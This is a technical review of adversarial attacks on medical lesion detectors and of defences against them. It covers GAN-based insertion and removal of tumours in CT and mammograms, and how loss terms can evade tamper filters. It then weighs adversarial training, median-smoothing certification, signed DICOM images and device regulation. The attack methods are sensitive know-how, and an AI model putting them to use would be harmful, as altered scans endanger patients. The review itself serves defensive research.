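| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training made two readers better at recognising altered images and the third, who was the least experienced, worse. Even the best result would be of little use in a clinic where alterations are rare. In a set of 1,000 images with one altered, a reader who recognised 71% of altered images and 94% of real ones would probably notice the altered image but would also wrongly suspect about 60 real ones. The readers made no diagnosis, so the study does not show how many of the cancers removed from the images they would have missed.

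In the second study, radiologists did make diagnoses. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that alters lung CT scans. It cuts out a small cube around a chosen spot, blanks the cube's centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise to hide the blur and pastes the cube back. The process is automatic, so malware could run it inside a hospital. In an authorised but covert test at a working hospital, the researchers also connected a device to a CT scanner and used it to intercept and alter scans.

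Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that some had been changed. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with an added tumour. Where the program had removed every nodule, they found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) according to the results table, although the text gives 94%. In a second trial, the radiologists knew about the attack but still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. This trial had only five scans of each kind.

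Cruder editing worked much less well. When the researchers used software to paste real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists, who knew that some scans were fake, identified all ten but also called three of ten authentic scans fake.

Mirsky and colleagues tested the same scans on the software that won a 2017 competition to diagnose lung cancer. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluate the Malignancy of Pulmonary Nodules*, describe its design. A three-dimensional network predicts boxes around nodules directly, and its designers compare it to YOLO and SSD. It resembles the proposal step of Faster R-CNN, but with "nodule" as the only class it needs no second step to classify the proposals, so it is a one-stage detector. A separate classifier then estimates the probability of cancer for each of the five highest-scoring nodules. The software combines these probabilities,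 p₁ to p₅, with a small probability p₀ that the patient has a cancer none of them explains:

P(cancer) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

Suppose p₀ is 0.01, one nodule has a probability of 0.80, and the other four have 0.02 each. The patient's probability is then 0.82, and it falls to 0.09 if the first nodule disappears. Hiding one lesion can therefore change the result for the whole patient.

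The software reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours. According to the paper's text, the attack fooled the software completely, but in the results table the software still reported cancer in four of the 30 scans with removed nodules. This is a rare case in which someone deliberately made a one-stage lesion detector miss lesions. However, it is weak evidence about the detector's adversarial robustness, because the nodules were no longer in the scans.

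The third study, *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2018), gives some idea of the technical limits at the time. The altered mammograms were very small. At 256 by 256 pixels, the alterations clearly worsened one radiologist's diagnoses but not those of the other two. At 512 by 408 pixels, all three diagnosed less accurately, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.69 on altered images and 0.77 to 0.84 on originals. But they also recognised the altered images easily, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97, because the network left grid-like marks. Zhou and colleagues' images, made three years later, had more than ten times as many pixels and were much harder to recognise as altered.

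A radiologist may still have other evidence of a tumour that was removed from the image, such as an earlier mammogram or a lump the woman has noticed, but the altered image itself is of little help.

### How an empty output affects the reader

If the perturbation is faint, the main risk is that the reader trusts the detector. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. No experiment discussed here attacked the detector with an adversarial perturbation while radiologists read the images, so the best evidence comes from studies in which the software was wrong for other reasons or researchers only pretended to use it.

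Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied an early computer-aided detection (CAD) product. They chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the product had missed, either by drawing no marks or by marking only other places. Twenty readers saw the cases with the CAD output, and 19 others saw them without it.

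Readers with CAD found fewer cancers, especially where CAD had failed. According to a later paper, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), readers with CAD recognised 21% of the cancers that CAD had missed, compared with 46% for readers without CAD. The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, but the CAD group had 12 radiologists and the other group had six, so a difference in qualifications would probably have favoured the CAD group.

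Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same radiologists several times. Five radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, first without AI and then in three sessions with results that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had chosen these results and made 12 of them wrong, including "normal" results for four lung cancers. The radiologists missed these four cancers in 2.7% of readings without AI and in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings with the false result.

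The lowest of these rates came from the session in which the supposed AI drew boxes around its abnormal findings. The four cancers had no box in any session, so the researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved the readers effort that they could spend on the images without boxes. Practice could also explain the lower rate, because this session always came last.

These two experiments suggest how many visible tumours a reader would still find after an attack. In the CAD experiment, readers found 46% as many cancers with the false output as without it (21/46). In the chest X-ray experiment, they found 69% to 81% as many. The second range seems more relevant to an attack. The cancers that CAD misses without an attack are often hard for people to find too, whereas an attacker can hide an obvious tumour, like those the chest radiologists almost never missed when reading alone. But the estimate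 is imprecise because it comes from only four cancers and five readers.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested a modern commercial product on a much larger set of cases and found a smaller effect. Radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and read them again with AI at least six weeks later. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The loss was greater for small tumours, with the number found falling from 134 to 119 for invasive cancers of up to 15 mm and from 134 to 128 for larger ones.

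Some of the 39 losses may be ordinary variation between two readings, and the AI's threshold was set for normal screening, where far fewer women have cancer. But most changes were from positive to negative. The first reader changed 66 assessments in that direction and only two in the other, while the second changed 102 and four. Of the assessments changed to negative, 25 of the first reader's and 32 of the second's were cancers. If readers drop their own suspicions when the AI reports nothing suspicious, an attacker who hides a tumour from the AI could also lead a reader to drop a correct finding.

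AI can improve screening overall despite automation bias. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity in the MASAI trial was higher with AI than with ordinary double reading. The oncology website ecancer reports that women in the AI group were also less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced breast cancer in the two years after screening. The software in the trial was working normally, so readers who trusted it were usually right to do so, but an attack would exploit that trust.

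The evidence from colonoscopy is more indirect. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, reports that endoscopists who look more at the edges of the screen and of the bowel tend to find more lesions. A detector's boxes could reduce this search by drawing the eye to one place, but the gaze studies did not test that. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* separates polyps that 11 beginners never looked at from polyps they looked at but failed to recognise. A hidden box could contribute to either error. An experiment that removed boxes from some polyps and tracked the endoscopist's eyes would show which error is more common.

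### Whether visible errors are easier to correct

A false box shows the reader where to look, so it should be easier to correct than a missing one. Experience with older CAD supports this. The product that Alberdi and colleagues used drew about two marks per examination, nearly all of them false. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD marks. Even so, the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7% after CAD was introduced, although some of the extra recalls found cancers.

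Readers seem less likely to reject false marks when they see few of them or lack experience. In the chest X-ray experiment, eight healthy patients had a false "abnormal" result. The radiologists recommended a follow-up scan in 51.4% of readings without AI and 80.5% with a false box. That 29-percentage-point rise is larger than the 18-point rise in missed cancers in the same session. The eight images were evidently difficult, since radiologists were wrong about half the time without AI.

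*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false AI marks affected readers of scans of blood vessels in the brain. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with the false marks. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so the differences between groups are imprecise.

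Experience only partly protected radiologists against wrong labels. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers chose the correct category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

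A wrong category does not always change whether a woman is recalled, so these figures overstate the number of wrong clinical decisions. They still show that a reader can see the lesion and its label and fail to correct the label. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions that the experiment measured responses to simulated advice rather than to a working product.

The clearest advantage of a false box is that the tests after a recall will usually show that the woman has no cancer. A malignant mass that the radiologist accepts as "benign" may not be tested further, so this wrong label is about as hard to recover from as a missing box.

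### Where a reader could still find a hidden lesion

The detector's role determines how many people examine the image after an attack. In an invented mammography example with 100 visible cancers, a radiologist alone finds 70, the detector alone finds 75, a radiologist with the detector finds 85, and two radiologists with the detector find 90. An attacker then hides all 100 cancers from the detector. Where the radiologist sees the detector's empty output, the table is based on the assumption that this reduces the number of cancers found by as much as in the CAD and chest X-ray experiments.

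| Role of the detector | Found without attack | Found under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader, and the radiologist keeps every finding made alone | 85 | 70 |
| Second reader, and its empty output sways the radiologist | 85 | 32 to 57 |
| Triage from two radiologists to one, who sees the output | 90 | 32 to 57 |
| Triage, with no reader for low scores | At most 75 | 0 |
| Sole reader | 75 | 0 |

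In colonoscopy, the detector runs live, so the endoscopist has to notice the polyp while it is in view. Unless someone reviews a recording, the next chance may be another colonoscopy years later. The attacker has to hide the polyp in frame after frame. If a polyp is visible for 40 frames and the attack succeeds independently in 95% of them, the chance that no box ever appears is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The true chance is probably higher because neighbouring frames look alike. Even if a box does appear, a single frame may be too brief to help.

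A second reader in mammography should leave the radiologist's own findings intact. The US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret a mammogram before they see CAD marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. Alberdi and colleagues gave their readers a similar instruction, yet the readers with CAD still found fewer cancers. It would be safer to record the radiologist's decision before showing the detector's output, and to let the output add suspicious findings but not remove any.

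Some programmes could instead use the detector to replace one of two human readers. The remaining radiologist can read without seeing its output, and the case goes to a discussion if either reader flags it. A tumour hidden from the detector could still be missed there if the participants treat the detector's result as a vote against recall.

In a triage system like the one in MASAI, an attack that lowers the score could leave a tumour unmarked and the examination with only one reader. That reader might also be less alert, because cancers are rare among low-scoring examinations. In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists reading without AI recalled 81% of the women with cancer, whereas radiologists in ordinary screening had recalled 61% of the same women. The researchers attribute this difference to the high share of cancers in the study, which made its radiologists readier to suspect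 one.

A Swedish lung-screening pilot, *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, shows why using a detector as the sole reader is appealing. Its software correctly classed 489 of 990 CT scans as negative, which could have cut the reading workload by 49%, and it missed none of the lung cancers treated during the study. But if an attack made the detector miss a cancer and no person read the scan, the patient would have to wait for symptoms or the next screening scan, which the attacker might also alter.

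A programme could recover some of the lost protection by having radiologists read a random sample of the examinations that the detector passes. In the earlier example, where an attack hid 43 cancers among 10,000 women, a 5% sample would include about two of the cancers. That would help few of the affected women directly, but an obvious tumour with a score near zero would give staff reason to investigate the detector and the image files long before interval cancers revealed the problem.

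## Whether training, filtering or certification can protect a lesion detector

Radiologists would catch only some of the lesions that an attack hides, and none where the detector works alone. Developers have therefore tried to make the network itself withstand perturbed images, mainly through adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images labeled with the correct bounding boxes.

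### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the worst version of each image within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss, as an attacker would, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the software runs projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current weights, then updates them to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. It computes new perturbations for the next batch because every update changes the gradients, and a perturbation made for the old weights may have little effect on the new ones. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about 11 forward and backward passes instead of one.

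The developer of a detector must also choose which part of the loss the inner step of adversarial training should increase. A network trained only on perturbations that move boxes may not learn to resist ones that delete them. For screening, training should include perturbations that push lesion scores below the detection threshold.

The budget must also be small enough to leave faint lesions visible. On the intensity scale of the nodule detector that Highton and colleagues tested, an ε of about 4.3/255 can erase a nodule 45 Hounsfield units brighter than its surroundings. Training at 8/255 while keeping the nodule's box label would teach the network to draw boxes where no nodule is visible, which would probably lead to more false boxes on scans of healthy people.

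Some researchers save time by computing the perturbations once, against the original weights, and training on that fixed set of images. This no longer solves the min-max problem, because they do the inner maximization only for the original weights, which training soon changes.

### What fixed training images did for YOLOv3

Winter and colleagues used a fixed set of this kind. They trained a YOLOv3, already trained on COCO photographs, for another 50 epochs on attacked photographs from PASCAL VOC, then measured mAP on separate test photographs. The table gives mAP in per cent. CAA and EBAD are the two mislabelling attacks, and the number after each name is its strength setting. OSFD is the attack that distorts the network's internal features.

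| Extra training on | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

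Training on OSFD images raised mAP under OSFD from 6.6% to 69.1% and lowered clean mAP by only 2.3 points. The resulting detector was weakest on strong EBAD images, where mAP reached only 53.5%. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD ones raised this to 64.8%, with almost no loss on the other images. Training on the universal Phantom Sponges pattern helped much less against the other attacks, perhaps because the network saw the same pattern every time.

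The paper recommends training only on attacked images. The evidence is strong for CAA training, where cutting the share of attacked images to a quarter reduced mAP under OSFD from 53.0% to 23.0%. It is weaker for OSFD training, where the same cut reduced mAP under OSFD only from 69.1% to 64.1% and raised clean mAP slightly, from 73.5% to 74.1%. Clean mAP was lower, at 71.8%, with half the images attacked than with either a quarter or all of them attacked, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

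Training on OSFD images lowered clean mAP more for the two-stage Faster R-CNN, from 79.3% to 74.5%, but raised its mAP under OSFD from 3.4% to 67.4%.

In screening, a loss of sensitivity on clean images affects every patient whose image is unaltered, while the gain helps only those whose images someone has altered. Suppose adversarial training lowers sensitivity by 1 percentage point on clean images and raises it by 80 points on attacked ones. The detector then finds more cancers with the training than without it only if attackers perturb the images of more than one cancer in 81. This threshold is lower if the clean loss is close to zero, as some of the medical experiments below suggest it can be.

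### Whether the attacker had the defended weights

Testing a defended detector requires a new attack computed against its new weights. A test that reuses perturbations made for the old weights measures only how well those perturbations transfer to the defended model.

Winter and colleagues tested the defended detectors on "the same set of attacks" as before, but do not say whether this means the same methods or the same images. They seem to have reused the images, because a working attack on a defended detector's own weights should lower its mAP, and two detectors scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The detector trained on OSFD scored 73.9% on images from a weaker CAA attack and 73.5% on clean images. The one trained on EBAD 50 scored 70.0% on images from a weaker EBAD attack and 68.7% on clean images.

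The effect of extra training on clean images supports the same conclusion. This training included no defence, yet it raised mAP under the weaker EBAD attack from 22.0% to 48.7%. The paper attributes the gain to the closer match between training and test photographs. Outdated perturbations would also explain it, as well as why the same training barely helped against OSFD, the attack that transfers best between models.

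The 69.1% is therefore good evidence of protection against someone who has an older copy of the detector, or the public weights its developer started from. A hospital could realistically face such an attacker. The result doesn't show that the detector is protected against someone with the current weights, who could run OSFD again and might bring mAP back down.

A convincing test would run PGD with many steps and several random starts against the defended weights, using a loss designed to hide objects. It would raise the perturbation budget ε until mAP approached zero. If the detector still worked at a very large budget, the attack would be faulty, and its failure at small budgets would not be evidence of robustness. This can easily happen, as in the chest X-ray tests by Ghamizi and colleagues, where classifiers scored better under a larger budget.

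Developers of medical detectors might gain some robustness more easily by changing the backbone. According to Winter and colleagues, researchers found in 2025 that detectors became much more robust when they started from a backbone pretrained on adversarial images. Most published lesion detectors already start from public pretrained weights, so switching to robust ones would be a small change, though developers would still need to test them on lesions.

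### Adversarial training on medical images

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) follows the min-max method more closely than any other medical experiment. The researchers scanned a plastic phantom with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 mm wide and used 30,000 of the images, each with one faint insert or none. Human observers rated from 0 to 3 how sure they were that they could see an insert, and marked its centre. The researchers trained a U-Net to reproduce both the ratings and the marked centres.

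During the defence, the software computed new perturbations as training went on and gave clean and perturbed images equal weight:

L̄ = ½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + δ, y).

The researchers had first tried a method that needed less computation, retraining the network several times on adversarial examples made against its previous version, but the network became no more robust. This suggests that training on a fixed set of adversarial examples may not protect a detector.

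Their main test was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed ε and searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. It changed the confidence rating in 52% of images before the defence and 7% after. When training also included perturbations aimed at the position of the insert, the attack changed the rating in 13%. The paper says the attack failed to find perturbations, so the researchers apparently reran it on the hardened network. They found no significant loss in the network's ability to detect and locate inserts in clean images.

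The 7% may be too optimistic. An attack with full access and no fixed size limit should succeed almost every time on an undefended network, but this one succeeded only about half the time. The U-Net outputs its confidence as a single number, which the researchers had to convert into four artificial class scores to use attacks written for classifiers. That conversion may have weakened the attack both before and after the defence. The simpler one-step FGSM attack almost never succeeded at an ε of up to 0.01, but its success rate still reached about 60% near an ε of 0.1. Phantoms are also much simpler than patients, and this network returns one position instead of a list of boxes.

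Liu, Setio and colleagues (2020), in *No Surprises*, worked with real lesions. Their two-stage system looks for lung nodules on CT. Its first stage proposes candidates, and a second network examines a small cube around each one and decides whether it is a nodule. Only the second network received adversarial training. The training data came from 6,488 scans, and the researchers added three kinds of difficult example:

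- Synthetic nodules. A generator turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a nodule. PGD adjusted the code, not the pixels, until the generator produced a nodule that the network scored poorly.
- Real nodules with a perturbation that lowered their score.
- Pure noise patterns that the network mistook for nodules.

Adding synthetic nodules to the training data helped most on clean scans. The researchers tested the system on 272 scans from an American screening trial, chosen to match a screening population in which 73% had no nodules. Sensitivity, averaged over seven false-mark rates ranging from one-eighth to eight per scan, rose from 83.6% to 87.9%. At one-eighth of a false mark per scan, the strictest rate, it rose from 54% to 74%. Adding perturbed nodules and noise instead gave an average of 85.6%. The confidence intervals overlap widely because the scans contained only 131 nodules,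 but neither kind of training appeared to harm normal performance.

The next table shows the second network's average score for real nodules before and after perturbation, and for perturbed tissue without a nodule. A robust network would have high scores in the first two columns and a low score in the third.

| Added to the training data | Clean nodules | Perturbed nodules | Perturbed healthy tissue |
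|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Synthetic nodules | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Perturbed images and noise patterns | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Random Poisson noise | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The last row casts doubt on the nearly complete defence that the third row appears to show. Training on Poisson noise, the ordinary graininess of an X-ray image, raised the score of perturbed nodules from 0.25 to 0.78, even though this noise was not computed to fool the network. Either random noise gives this network real protection, or almost any change in training is enough to spoil perturbations made for the old weights. Liu and colleagues computed both their training perturbations and the perturbed healthy tissue against the original network, so the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. They concede that the same techniques can defeat the hardened networks, but say they found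 this hard to do in practice without visible artefacts. That difficulty suggests some real robustness, but they give no figures for it.

The study also leaves the first stage undefended, so an attacker could still hide a nodule from it. In a one-stage detector, adversarial training would have to protect the whole network at once, with hundreds of thousands of candidates per image instead of one small cube.

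*Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker* is the only one of these medical experiments to train a one-stage lesion detector. It added misleading pictures of bowel lining to the training data of a YOLO polyp detector to reduce false alarms. The paper cites an average of five false alarms a minute for existing systems, or 75 to 100 in a typical examination.

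| Images | Training | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir, public | Original data | 0.941 | 0.940 |
| Kvasir, public | With misleading pictures | 0.983 | 0.956 |
| Hospital | Original data | 0.894 | 0.813 |
| Hospital | With misleading pictures | 0.942 | 0.845 |

Precision improved clearly. The gain in sensitivity is less certain because the test sets were small, with about 100 Kvasir images and 150 from the hospital, a tenth of each collection. On Kvasir, a gain of 0.016 means detecting one or two more polyps. Training on ordinary noise-like perturbations helped less, giving a precision of 0.952 on Kvasir.

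The misleading pictures helped only when the generator had learned from background tissue alone. A version that had also learned from polyps sometimes generated a polyp, which was labelled as background in the training data, and the detector's sensitivity on Kvasir fell to 0.930. Making the attack more aggressive with a larger step size raised the share of pictures that produced false alarms from 89% to 95%, but the detector trained on them was less accurate.

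The improved detectors were tested only on unaltered images, so these results do not measure adversarial robustness. Reducing false boxes does not make a polyp harder to hide, and it might make hiding one easier if the detector has learned to require stronger evidence before it draws a box.

### Filters that flag altered images

A filter leaves the detector unchanged and checks images for signs of tampering. If it flags an examination, the clinic can send it to a radiologist, so a false flag adds only one extra reading. In a programme of 100,000 examinations, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of them would add 1,000 readings. That extra work is acceptable if the filter catches most attacks.

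Ma and colleagues reported strong results for such a filter against attackers who ignored it. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) examined attackers who know about the defence and design the perturbation to defeat both the network and the defence. They rebuilt five published defences for medical networks that do not draw boxes, and report that they evaded all five.

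One of these defences is a filter that records the activity in the network's last hidden layer for many clean images and fits a Gaussian distribution to it. An image whose activity is improbable under that distribution counts as altered. If h(x) is the activity and μ its average over clean images, an attacker can evade the filter by maximising something like

L(x + δ, y) − c · ‖h(x + δ) − μ‖².

The first part makes the network give the wrong answer, the second keeps its internal activity close to normal, and c sets the balance between them. The filter uses a more complicated formula that accounts for how the activities vary together, but attacks on that formula were numerically unstable. Perturbations computed with the plain squared distance also passed the original filter.

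The other defences required different adjustments:

- One combined adversarial training with a separate Gaussian for each class. Levy and colleagues first lowered the score of the true class to find the easiest wrong one, then moved the image towards what the filter regarded as a normal example of that class.
- An ensemble averaged the answers of several networks that classified lung nodules. The attackers computed a one-step perturbation for each network separately and used the average of them all.
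- A denoiser, built into the network, was meant to resist attackers without the weights. The attackers trained several networks with the same defence and transferred perturbations from those.
- Extra layers made the gradients harder to follow. Many small steps and a choice of several attack methods overcame them.

These results show that a filter's success against attacks not designed to avoid it is weak evidence that it is secure, though they do not prove that every filter fails. A developer who reports that no adaptive attack can be crafted has usually shown only that particular attempts did not work. Ruling out every attack would take a mathematical proof. Even a filter without usable gradients may be open to attack, since the attacker can substitute a simpler function that behaves similarly, as happened with the Gaussian.

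Hidden lesions may be especially hard for filters to catch. SCEME, a filter for everyday objects, checks whether each detected object fits its surroundings. According to Winter and colleagues, it builds a profile for each region the detector has found, so it would not check a lesion that has no box. They also list an attack, ADC, designed to get past checks of this kind. A filter based on the detector's internal activity would examine the whole image, but a vanishing attack is meant to make a lesion resemble normal tissue, which is the most common pattern in the clean data. Researchers could use existing tools to test whether this makes hidden lesions harder to flag than wrong labels.

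### Certification by median smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the output by more than a stated amount. The proof holds even if the attacker has the model's weights and knows about the defence. Winter and colleagues describe median smoothing, introduced by Chiang and colleagues (2020), as the first certified defence for object detectors that works with any model and needs no retraining.

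The software makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs the detector on all of them. Since the number of boxes varies between copies, it has to arrange each copy's boxes into a list of fixed length, so that detection becomes the prediction of a set of numbers. It then reports the median across the copies of each number, such as a box's left edge or score.

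Let h_p(x) be the value below which a share p of the results falls, so that h_0.5(x) is the median. For every perturbation δ whose overall length ‖δ‖₂ is at most ε,

h_a(x) ≤ h_0.5(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy images, one centred on the original image and the other on the attacked image. If the attack moves the centre by at most one standard deviation of the noise, a result that occurs half the time in one cloud occurs between 16% and 84% of the time in the other.

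Suppose ε equals σ and the software uses 1,000 noisy copies. It sorts the 1,000 scores for a lesion and takes the 159th from the bottom. If that score is 0.31 and the confidence threshold is 0.25, no perturbation within the budget can push the median score below the threshold. The same calculation at the upper end can certify that an attacker cannot create a false box. In practice, the software leaves a small margin because 1,000 copies give only an estimate of the true percentiles.

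Applying the bounds to all four edges of a box limits how far the box can move. If each edge of a box 100 pixels square can shift by up to 6 pixels, the worst case is a box 88 pixels square, which has an IoU of 0.77 with the original. For a box 20 pixels square, the worst case is 8 pixels square, with an IoU of 0.16. That is a miss even under the lenient threshold of 0.2 used in the mammography study by Chatzopoulos and Jodogne. The edges of small boxes may shift less than those of large boxes, but the same shift lowers a small box's IoU far more.

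The noise that median smoothing adds can hide small, faint lesions. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 64 grey levels out of 255. Suppose a lesion is only 16 levels brighter than its surroundings. If it is 21 pixels across, it covers about 350 pixels, and averaging over that area reduces the noise to 64/√350, or 3.4 levels, so an ideal detector could still find it. If it is 5 pixels across, it covers only about 20 pixels, the averaged noise is 14 levels, and the lesion is barely distinguishable from the noise. Median smoothing would then miss the lesion in every examination, whether or not the image had been attacked.

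The guarantee is also smaller than it may appear, because ε here limits the combined length of all the pixel changes, not the change to any single pixel. In the earlier worked example, hiding a mass took about one grey level in each of 173,056 pixels. That change has a length of √173,056 / 255 = 1.63, which is 6.5 times σ. To certify against a change that large, the lower bound would have to be a percentile so extreme that the software would need about 25 billion noisy copies to observe it once. With ε equal to σ, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.15 grey levels per pixel when spread over the whole image, which is too small to include that attack. A larger σ would extend the guarantee, but the added noise would obscure more lesions.

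Computing time also limits the method. If one pass takes 0.02 seconds, 1,000 copies of each of four mammograms take 80 seconds, which is acceptable for stored images. Live colonoscopy at 25 frames a second would need 25,000 passes every second.

For now, median smoothing could at most certify large, obvious lesions against extremely small perturbations. It would still be worth running on a lesion detector, because no later attack could invalidate the share of lesions certified at each size.

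### Signed images and restricted access

A hospital can also try to make sure that the image reaching the detector is the one the scanner produced. Levy and colleagues recommend this over the defences they broke, and point out that DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supports digital signatures.

The scanner signs the image's hash with a secret key, and the detector's software checks the signature with a matching public key. Changing a single pixel by one grey level makes the check fail. A hash alone would be weaker, since an attacker who can replace the image may also be able to replace the hash stored with it. Producing a valid signature requires the secret key. The method works against any perturbation, including kinds not yet invented, and against tumours that a generative network has added or removed, and it does not reduce the detector's sensitivity.

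Signing would have exposed the kind of interception that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated between a scanner and a hospital's network, if the scanner had signed the image before sending it. Signing does not help if someone alters the scene, for instance with a printed pattern on a camera lens, or controls the scanner. Control of the scanner matters for billing fraud, where the clinic owns the equipment. For signing to work there, the secret key would have to be stored in hardware that the clinic cannot open, and the insurer would have to reject unsigned images.

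The main practical obstacle to using signatures is that legitimate processing, such as contrast enhancement, lossy compression and resizing, changes pixels and invalidates the signature. Each program that does this would need to check the old signature and add its own, or the detector would have to start from the original file. The check also has to happen just before the network receives the image, because any change made after the check goes unnoticed.

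Restricting access makes the images and the model harder to obtain. Levy and colleagues describe three ways into a hospital's image archive: the internet, the hospital's wireless network and physical access to the equipment. They cite reports of breaches at more than 500 American healthcare organisations in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people, so attackers can reach these archives. They also note that an attacker could buy a commercial product and extract its model. Keeping the weights on a server the developer controls would prevent direct copying, though an attacker could still train a surrogate model.

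Signing and access control protect the image on its way to the detector, and adversarial training helps the detector withstand some of the attacks that get past them. A hospital with a limited budget should probably start with signing, because it works without having to predict the type of attack.

### What device rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make the model fail, and it explicitly mentions adversarial examples. Lesion detectors that need approval from an independent body as medical devices are high-risk under the Act. In July 2026, the EU postponed the requirement for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Until then, makers have to follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force since May 2021, which requires information security and protection against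 unauthorised access but does not mention adversarial examples.

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new submissions for connected devices since March 2023. The maker must have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, provide updates and list the software components. The section does not mention adversarial examples. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 does list model evasion among the threats to AI-enabled devices, but such guidance is not binding.

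Neither the AI Act nor section 524B specifies a perturbation budget, an attack to test against or a minimum sensitivity that a detector must keep. A manufacturer could therefore meet the wording of Article 15 with signed images, adversarial training or both. Regulators will have to judge whether a test against outdated perturbations counts as evidence.
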